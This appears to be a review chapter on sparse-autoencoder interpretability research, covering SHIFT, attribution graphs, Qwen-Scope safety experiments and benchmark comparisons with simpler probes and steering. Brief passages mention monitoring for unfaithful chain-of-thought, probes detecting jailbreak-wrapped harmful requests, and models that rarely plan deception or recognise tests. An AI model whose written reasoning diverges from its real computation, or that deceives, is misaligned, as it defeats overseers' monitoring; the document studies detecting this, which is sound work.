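The Gemma half of the study relied on Gemma Scope. In the first version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied only Pythia, using SAEs they had trained themselves. They described SAE training as the main bottleneck to working on larger models and expected public releases to remove it. Google published Gemma Scope four months later, and the 2025 version of the paper added Gemma 2 2B, which is about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. The group could probably have trained the Gemma SAEs itself. By the same calculation as for the other training runs, training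 narrow SAEs for all three sites in every layer would take just under 300 A100-hours, or about three days on four A100s, plus the work of finding good settings.

### Whether the classifier needed a dictionary

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the biographies were too easy a test. In Pythia, 10 of the 55 rejected latents came from the dictionary for the embedding layer, which gives each token a vector before the model processes any context. Removing only those 10 raised profession accuracy to 85.6% and worst-group accuracy to 72.3%, close to the figures for removing all 55, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from latents that respond to single words such as "she".

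The post then describes a test without any SAE, in which an ordinary linear probe was trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. The probe reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, it reached only 86.5%, so the choice of layer matters too.

The post deals mainly with Pythia. Gemma Scope has no dictionary for the embedding layer, so the latents that Marks and colleagues removed from Gemma all came from later in the model, though many may still respond to individual words. Deleting words also requires knowing that gender is the problem, while a person using SHIFT can discover this by reading the latents. SHIFT's advantage is small with these biographies because anyone who reads a few of them can see the pattern.

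The original comparison included the concept bottleneck probe, another method that needs no SAE. It classifies a text using only how closely the model's representation of the text matches each concept on a list. On Gemma, it reached 90.2% accuracy for profession and 86.7% for the worst group, well above SHIFT without retraining and somewhat below SHIFT with retraining. Someone has to write the list, which again limits the probe to properties that people have thought of.

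*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* proposes harder tests, in which no list of words could separate the two properties. One is to make a reward model, which scores answers during training, give less weight to flattery and more to correctness. Another is to tell apart models that behave identically but have different aims. According to the post, no known study had used SHIFT to separate safety-relevant concepts in this way.

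In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) attempted a somewhat harder separation, which was to remove Gemma 2 9B's stereotypes about names, professions and education while preserving its ability to recognise demographic groups. Deleting gendered words would not work, because the model must still be able to use them. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession and left the recognition of names intact. For bias about education, choosing latents by correlation worked better. The dictionaries probably came from Gemma Scope, whose full coverage of this model helps when researchers don't know which layer matters.

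### Attribution graphs and the circuit tracer

SHIFT produces a list of latents, but to explain how a model gets from its input to its answer, researchers also need the connections between them. Marks and colleagues estimated these connections in a study of how two models choose between "has" and "have" after a phrase like "The girls that the teacher sees". Both models had latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others that detect the clause between the subject and its verb. Gemma's circuit also contained latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number, which nobody had specified beforehand.

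To check a circuit C, they held everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the full model's performance m(M) survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here, m(∅) is the performance with everything held at its average. About 500 nodes (latents and SAE error terms) explained most of Gemma's performance, whereas it took around 50,000 neurons to explain half of it. The circuit that the researchers interpreted by hand had only 223 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it explains about a fifth of the model's performance on this task.

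An attribution graph shows the connections for one prompt. To build it, researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder and hold the attention patterns fixed. The nodes, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines them, are the prompt's tokens, the latents active at each layer and position, and the candidates for the next token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the weight of the edge from a source s to a target t as:

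A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

An edge's weight is the source latent's activation multiplied by how much the target's score changes per unit of that activation. This second factor depends on the source's direction, the fixed attention patterns, and the target's detector. Suppose a latent for "she" fires at 4.0 and adds 0.5 per unit of activation to the score of a later latent that promotes the word "woman". The edge has a weight of 2.0. If the later latent's inputs add up to 2.5, the "she" latent accounts for 80% of them. Researchers delete edges with negligible weights and try to explain what remains. Because attention is held fixed, the graph cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. According to its title, Neuronpedia's April 2026 update introduces circuit tracing with attention, which addresses this gap.

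Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote a free library called circuit tracer that builds these graphs for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced it, together with a version on Neuronpedia built by Decode Research. Visitors can enter a prompt, annotate its graph, and change a latent's activation to see how the output responds. The first graphs for Gemma 2 2B used transcoders from Gemma Scope. Without that release, the fellows would have had to train transcoders for all 26 layers before showing that the tool worked on this model.

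*Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post, studies how Gemma 2 2B represents gender by examining what drives the latents that produce the words "man" and "woman". Counting only inputs above a minimum size, gender-related latents supplied 73.8% of the input for "woman" but only 28.8% for "man". In steering tests, pushing the female-related latents down at a strength of just −0.1 turned "woman" into "man", while pushing the male-related latents down at −1.0 did not produce a female word. The post concludes that the model treats people as male unless female latents are active. A quick check in other languages suggested the same default in German and French but a female default in Spanish.

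The steering supports the author's reading, but the answer could also have stayed at "man" because the male-related group was missing some relevant latents. A direction computed from prompts about men and women might have revealed the same asymmetry without a transcoder. It could not have produced the 73.8% and 28.8% figures, because those are sums of the contributions of individual latents.

Other groups have applied circuit tracer to problems closer to safety. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* uses it to look for cases where a model's written reasoning differs from the computation behind its answer. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by the chat version of Gemma 2 2B is correct. The researchers ran circuit tracer on a single GPU with a Gemma Scope transcoder. Google released no dictionaries for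 that chat model, so the transcoder was presumably trained on the base model, which may have made the graphs less accurate.

*CodeCircuit* kept at most 8,192 latents per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or roughly 90 words, to limit memory use. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers appear only in long conversations or after many steps, where such a graph would be too large to build or read. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* handles longer text by tracing only selected tokens of the reasoning.

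A released dictionary saves little work if a study needs one trained on a different kind of data. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trained its own transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, using data assembled for its study of images and text. Google had released transcoders for the same model two months before the paper appeared, but it had trained them on text, and they probably came too late to help.

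Reading the graphs remains slow, and having a free transcoder does not reduce the work. *ADAG* (2026) points out that a circuit still takes much work to understand after researchers have found and verified it, and proposes using a language model for this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related latents, which researchers otherwise do by hand.

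### What an intervention confirms

Researchers usually test a guess about a latent by editing the latent and observing the output. If the output changes as predicted, the edit caused the change, but the unedited model may work differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several ways this can happen.

A careless edit can change more than the latent. In the earlier toy example of an SAE, deleting latent 3 from the reconstruction and passing the result on turns (3.0, 0.2, 1.1) into (3.0, 0, 0), so the model loses the unexplained 0.2 as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

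h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

D holds the latents' directions, and z and z′ are the latents' activations before and after the edit. The result in the toy case is (3.0, 0.2, 0), and any change in the output comes only from latent 3.

An edit can also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a published case in which the edited direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no influence on the output with a second part that could influence the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer. The opposite error occurs when a model has two routes to the same answer, since removing a latent it does use may then have no visible effect.

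In their grading of evidence, a targeted edit with the predicted effect counts as moderate support for a claim about mechanism, and stronger support requires checks on reconstruction error and on alternative routes. The claim that Gemma treats people as male by default needs this stronger support. SHIFT is useful without it, because it aims for a classifier that ignores gender, and the balanced test set measures that directly.

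### Toxicity and refusals in Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team tried its own dictionaries on two safety problems. In *Qwen-Scope*, the team tested whether a few latents could identify toxic text. For each of 13 languages, it took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and measured the share of each group in which each latent fired at least once. A latent's score is the toxic share minus the clean share, so one that fired on 62% of the toxic texts and 4% of the clean ones would score 0.58. The team kept up to ten of the highest-scoring latents at a layer and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired.

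On 1,000 held-out English texts, half of them toxic, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Catching 450 of the 500 toxic texts with 50 false alarms gives 0.90, while calling every text toxic gives 0.67. The team chose the best layer by its score on the held-out texts, which biases the result upward, but probably only slightly, because choosing the layer with the highest-scoring latent during the search usually gave nearly the same accuracy.

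The Qwen team also applied the latents it found in English to the other 12 languages. They worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. The larger model's latents transferred better. The team shows the scores for individual languages only in a chart, but the pattern suggests that some latents track toxicity in general while others track English insults. A safety team that relied on the English latents would miss more toxic text in the languages where labelled examples are hardest to find.

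Each alarm points to a particular latent and token, so a person can check what triggered it. Searching with 10% of the examples kept about 99% of the accuracy, averaged across the languages. But the search still uses labels, and the team reports no comparison with a linear probe trained on the same texts. The experiment therefore shows that the latents contain the information, but not whether the dictionary improved the classifier.

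For its second application, the team used an SAE at layer 30 of Qwen3 8B to look for gaps in safety training data. A language model selected safety-relevant latents by their labels, and the team checked which of them never fired on a sample of existing training examples. For each of these inactive latents, GPT-4 wrote a direct request and disguised versions of it, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers, refusing the harmful requests and helping with the harmless ones. The team kept a request only if it made the intended latent fire. The finished set activated 99.74% of the chosen latents, but high coverage was to be expected because the team had selected the examples for activating them.

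The more informative test was to fine-tune the model on this data. All the runs in the table also used 50,000 general examples.

| Safety examples added | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic from missing latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
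| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the data built from latents raised accuracy by 6 points. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, but the model also answered slightly more harmful ones. Every error rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which would fit 200 test requests of each kind. If so, the model answered four more harmful requests, which could be chance, and refused 28 fewer harmless ones, which probably is not.

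The new data reduced needless refusals, making a safe model more useful, and did so with a fifteenth as many examples as the largest run shown here. The Qwen team describes the result as improved safety, which fits the combined accuracy better than the rate of harmful answers. An outside group could repeat the experiment because the dictionary is published and the real safety examples came from the public WildJailbreak collection.

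### Comparing datasets and comparing models

The idea of using latents to fill gaps in a dataset came from academic work that the Qwen team cites. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the relevant latents that fire on a large reference collection for a task, then measure what share of these also fire on a smaller training set. If 200 relevant latents fire on the reference collection and 150 of them also fire on the training set, the coverage is 0.75, and the other 50 become targets for new examples.

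Across the datasets Li and colleagues tested, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training. On a test of following instructions, their method with 2,000 synthetic examples matched MAGPIE, an earlier method that used 300,000. Toxicity detection and reward modelling also improved. They trained their own SAE, so the study did not depend on a release. Clusters of ordinary activation vectors guided the synthesis less well than latents did. That comparison gives some direct support for using a dictionary, though Li and colleagues were testing their own method.

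Researchers can also use latents to measure how far two tests overlap. The Qwen team recorded which latents fire at the end of each question in several benchmarks. Of the latents that fire on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% also fire on the harder MATH benchmark, while only 10% of the latents that fire on MATH also fire on GSM8K. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap in latents correlated with similarity in models' scores at 0.68, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability. Safety researchers could use the same method to check whether a new test adds anything to the ones they already run.

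Comparing which latents fire before and after fine-tuning might reveal what the training did. *Qwen-Scope* lists this comparison among directions for future research but reports no experiment on it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) takes a similar approach, using edits to individual facts to locate knowledge in attribution graphs. It relies on circuit tracer and on a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 426,000 latents, which Piotrowski and Hanna released in 2025. Few universities could easily have trained such a transcoder. Fine-tuning is harder to study than an edit to one fact because it can change many things at once, and a dictionary made for the original model may have no latent for behaviour that the training introduced.

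### Searches that fail

Researchers can't estimate from these studies how likely a similar search is to succeed. Groups that don't find a convincing latent usually move on without publishing, so the number of attempts is unknown, and even a long list of successes wouldn't reveal the success rate.

False leads are easy to find in a large dictionary. Dictionaries with 16,384 latents for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers contain about 426,000 latents in total. If each unrelated latent has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing relevant in a small sample, a search through all the layers will turn up about 43 false leads. Researchers can eliminate most of these by testing the latents on new examples and intervening on them, but they seldom report how many candidates they discarded.

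The Qwen team published one failure, which involved reinforcement learning, where a model generates several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. The team first tried to produce better answers by steering with latents, but steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent. The team then used steering to generate endlessly repetitive answers as examples of what to avoid, and this reduced repetition in all three models it tried.

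Negative results can also take a long time to appear. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* mentions that its results were found in December and went unshared until they were posted in whatever form was possible. When Anthropic announced circuit tracer, it also published a batch of graphs that nobody had analysed yet and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them. Counting how many of those graphs people explained, and how many they gave up on, would be a start towards a success rate.

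## Benchmark comparisons with simpler methods

A benchmark fixes its tasks in advance and reports every score, so it can show how often a method succeeds, which exploratory studies leave unknown. It also needs a baseline, the score of a simpler method on the same task. Without a baseline, a high score like the Qwen team's on toxic text doesn't show whether the dictionary helped.

The right baseline depends on what the dictionary is for. A researcher who wants to detect a property can compare the dictionary with an ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations. For steering, the baseline may be a prompt or a direction computed from labelled examples. To test whether a dictionary captured anything about the model during training, researchers can compare it with a dictionary whose directions are random.

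From January 2025 onwards, several groups published benchmark comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods, and SAEs did worse in most of them. Most of the tests used Gemma Scope, so Google's release let outsiders test the method as well as use it.

### Probes on latents and probes on activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 113 classification tasks. Two of its authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on Gemma Scope, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

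An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents can't contain information about the text that the vector lacks. A probe on latents can only do better than a probe on the vector if the dictionary makes the right answer easier to learn. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, which can usually fit any labelling of 1,024 examples, even a random one. A probe on only 16 latents is much less able to overfit. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help most when examples are few or faulty.

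The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, the researchers took the activation vector at the last token in layer 20 and encoded it with a Gemma Scope dictionary. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this probe with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

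With so many tasks and dictionaries, some SAE probe will score best by chance. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then recorded that method's score on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Given up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

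They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training examples to as few as two.
- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on texts of a different kind from the training texts, for example in another language.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of the first three difficulties, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks. When the kind of text changed, they often did worse than plain logistic regression. The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

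One task shows how a latent can fail on unfamiliar text. A Gemma Scope latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. The label named the right concept but omitted the restriction to English, which anyone using the latent for safety monitoring would need to know about.

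Some earlier results had been more favourable. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a biology-related misuse task. They had taken each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Switching to the highest activation on 60 of the tasks raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But now only the SAE probes could see the whole text. The researchers gave the baseline the same advantage with a probe that learns which tokens to look at:

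score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here, x_t is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is the direction the probe detects. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAE share to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE classifiers did better on safety-relevant datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues note that the only baselines in that comparison were probes that read a single token.

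The dictionaries seemed more useful for finding mistakes in the data. One latent fires on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels in CoLA at 25%. On the mislabelled sentences, this single latent was more accurate than logistic regression. Another latent, which fires on punctuation, distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

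The researchers also made both discoveries with logistic regression. Where its predictions disagreed with the CoLA labels, they found ungrammatical sentences labeled as grammatical. When they ran the human-or-ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because Neuronpedia already displays the texts that activate each latent. An SAE can also separate several cues that help predict the label, whereas a probe yields only one direction.

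### Harmful intent and unanswerable questions

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They chose this task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A dense probe can pick up accidental patterns in the training data, but they expected a probe on a few well-chosen latents to rely on what matters and so work on unfamiliar prompts.

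The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team added jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. It also wrapped some harmful text in an innocent request, such as asking how many words the text contains. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as finding synonyms.

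A linear probe at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, while the best single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap but still transferred less well than the linear probe, although the team had predicted they would transfer better.

The dictionaries were part of the problem. Google had trained the first suite's chat dictionaries on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, not real conversations. When the team fine-tuned the dictionaries on conversations, the single-latent probes improved considerably, though not enough to match the linear probe. Probes trained on an SAE's reconstruction also did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the dictionaries had lost some relevant information.

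The SAE also helped the linear probe in this experiment, because it was used to clean the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two training collections seemed to fire on question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and similar differences in format before training any probe. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone unless they had read the data by hand, but they accept that the method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* could probably have found it.

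They add that this kind of checking doesn't require a dictionary for the model one plans to train or monitor, because the fault is in the data. A university group could use Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope to inspect a dataset meant for a much larger model. Of the uses in these comparisons, this is the least affected by the lack of dictionaries for closed models.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model recognises that it can't answer a question from the information it has. This matters for safety because a model that doesn't notice may invent an answer. In the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries for the Gemma 2 chat model, they searched for single latents that separate answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. At layer 31, the best latents were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

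Neither method was reliable across four other kinds of question. Both did well on equations, where unanswerable examples contain an undefined variable. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where some latents did fairly well, and the latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original passages but was no better than the best single latent elsewhere.

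The comparison favoured the probe on the original passages because the probe had thousands of trained weights, while each latent had only a scale and an offset. Layer 20 did contain good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on the original passages had not selected them. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search method is at fault in such cases. A user can find these latents only with labelled examples of the new kind, which a probe can use too.

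### Steering and concept detection in AxBench

The best-known comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the Gemma 2 chat models, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. This should have favored the SAEs, because every concept had a latent whose label named it.

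For each concept, they assembled 144 training examples, half of them responses in which GPT-4o mini had worked in the concept and half ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned from these. The detection test added difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense. To test steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions while steering it with each method's direction. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept (C), whether it followed the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

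score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Because the effect depends on steering strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the best strength using half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four places.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
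|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means compares average activations with and without the concept, while ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering. Both need labelled examples, which cost less than $0.00006 each to generate. At that price, 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent, and the same number for each of 16,000 concepts would cost under $140. The Stanford group trained and released sets of such directions for all 16,000 concepts on its longer list. For someone who can name the concept in advance, these sets serve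 many of the same purposes as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Choosing the latent using the examples instead of its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection therefore came from labels that described the latents badly, and the dictionaries usually contained a latent that fired on the concept. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so the task was evidently easy to solve from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how to detect deception or flattery.

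Better latent selection did not improve steering, as both selection methods scored about 0.16. The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts but steered even worse than the latents, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it. In the 9B model, prompting steered far better than every method that edits activations. ReFT-r1 came closer to prompting in the 2B model. For the 2B model, the researchers had to use SAEs trained on the base model, which may have lowered their scores.

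Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result on another benchmark, where the goal was to make the Llama 3.1 8B chat model answer in a chosen language. A difference in means on the raw activations scored 84.5, and the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. They warn that the two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

### Choosing better latents for steering

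The main reply to AxBench is that the researchers steered with the wrong latents. Arad and colleagues (2025) argue that many latents can't steer at all, whatever their labels, and that steering works well with latents that strongly affect the model's output. A latent may respond to a property in the input without making that property more likely in the output.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this idea on 90 SAEs that they trained themselves on two Gemma models and a Qwen model. They gave each dictionary an interpretability score, based on how well its labels predict when its latents fire, and a steering score from the AxBench procedure. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is:

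τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The reported value was 0.298, which means that when two dictionaries differ in interpretability, the more interpretable one is also better for steering in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

They then chose latents by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. Let p_1 to p_k be the probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

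C = −(1/k) Σ log p_i

ΔC = C with the latent amplified − C without it

A latent that never affects the output has a ΔC of zero. Choosing latents with a large positive or negative ΔC improved steering by about 53% on average over the selection method of Arad and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of high-ranking latents and kept the best group for each SAE, which may overstate the gain a user should expect. Among the latents they selected, interpretability no longer predicted steering performance. This is a drawback for safety work, where people use a latent instead of an arbitrary direction so that they can understand what they are changing.

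Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came closest to overturning the AxBench result. After they selected and relabelled the latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs scored nearly as high as LoRA. LoRA scored 0.615 in the Stanford results, so SAEs at that level would be well ahead of the difference in means but still behind prompting. The procedure needs labelled data, which removes one reason for using an SAE. They also report that when they used only the parts of the procedure based on interpretability, the selected latents had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels.

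These replies show that AxBench underestimated what the dictionaries can do. But prompting still works better and a prompt takes minutes to write, so the replies don't show that a researcher with a known concept should begin with a dictionary. Activation steering is more attractive where prompting doesn't work, for instance when the model might recognise an instruction as a test, but AxBench doesn't cover such cases.

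### SAEBench and random dictionaries

Most developers compare a new dictionary with older dictionaries and not with other methods. The usual tool for this is SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Its tests include the following:

- How closely the reconstruction matches the activations, and how much the model's predictions suffer when it replaces them.
- How well a language model can predict from a latent's label which unseen texts will activate it.
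- How accurately one latent or a few can identify a property such as sentiment, language or profession.
- Whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- How well editing latents can make a model forget a body of knowledge.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing tasks on eight SAE designs from two years of development, using dictionaries that the SAEBench team had trained for Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

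High scores on tests like these might not mean that a dictionary has found the properties a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first examined this with artificial activations, so that they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a direction as found if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

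In the simpler version, every direction was equally common. TopK SAEs found 99.9% of the directions. The three other designs found almost none (BatchTopK found three out of 3,200), yet all three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared about once in 16 vectors and the rarest about once in 316,000. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, with about 71% of the variance explained.

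The uneven frequency of the directions helps explain the gap between those two percentages. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances. An SAE that learns only these can already reconstruct most of its input while missing the rare ones. If the same holds in language models, this is a problem for safety research, because a model may plan a deception very rarely. The result may not carry over, though, because real features are not independent of each other as the artificial directions were.

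On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was partly restricted, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version had fixed random directions. Another had fixed random detectors, so training could adjust only the thresholds and directions. In a third, the directions started at random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents per token.

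| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of labels | Probe on one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random detectors | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column casts the most doubt on the usual tests. Compared with the 0.50 expected from guessing, a dictionary with random directions achieved most of the improvement that a trained one did. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, which produces chance matches here as it does in exploratory searches.

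The paper's summary makes the random versions look better than they were, because it compares the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each test. No single random version matched the trained SAE on all four tests. In tests with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

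The version that came closest was also less random than its name suggests. A direction w that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can take the form

w = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, so w can have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The constrained dictionary could therefore still learn a great deal, and its success is weak evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

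Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the random versions and report the difference on each test. Researchers can't use the published dictionaries for this, because the random versions need the same data and settings as the trained one. But training each dictionary takes about 12 hours on one A100, which a university group can afford.

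### Whether the results condemn the method

After their experiment, Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research lower priority. They based this on their own result, the Stanford steering results, the 113 probing tasks and a study by Farrell and colleagues, who had tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons and found that editing latents worked less well than existing methods. The dictionaries also had known defects, such as missing features. SAEs had beaten good baselines in only a few cases, mostly involving simple concepts, as in stopping a model from writing regular expressions. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

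In the discussion under the post, Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, disagreed about what the probing experiments had tested. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers. The experiments assume that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which might be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. He also thinks that when an ordinary classifier does better, people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, since the task did not need it. He would prefer tests like SHIFT, in which a person chooses the latents and no data can separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted.

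One member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that he would have accepted a narrow loss. He thought a clear gap suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concept. Another participant doubted that the situation Marks describes would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Another objection in the same discussion is that a model's notion of harm may only partly overlap with the benchmark's definition of "harmful". An SAE that captured the model's notion perfectly would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though it would reveal more about the model. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict what the model will do, such as refuse, instead of how people would classify the prompt.

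The case against SAEs is strongest when researchers want to detect or produce a concept they can already name and give examples of. Groups at MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Google reached similar conclusions on different tasks. Part of the reason would apply to any dictionary, since latents are computed from activations that a probe can read directly. How far SAEs trail simpler methods is less certain, because several of the studies attributed some of the gap to poor labels, unsuitable training text or a bad choice of latent, which can all be improved. The tests also cover few models, mainly Gemma 2 and Llama 3, with public dictionaries from 2024.

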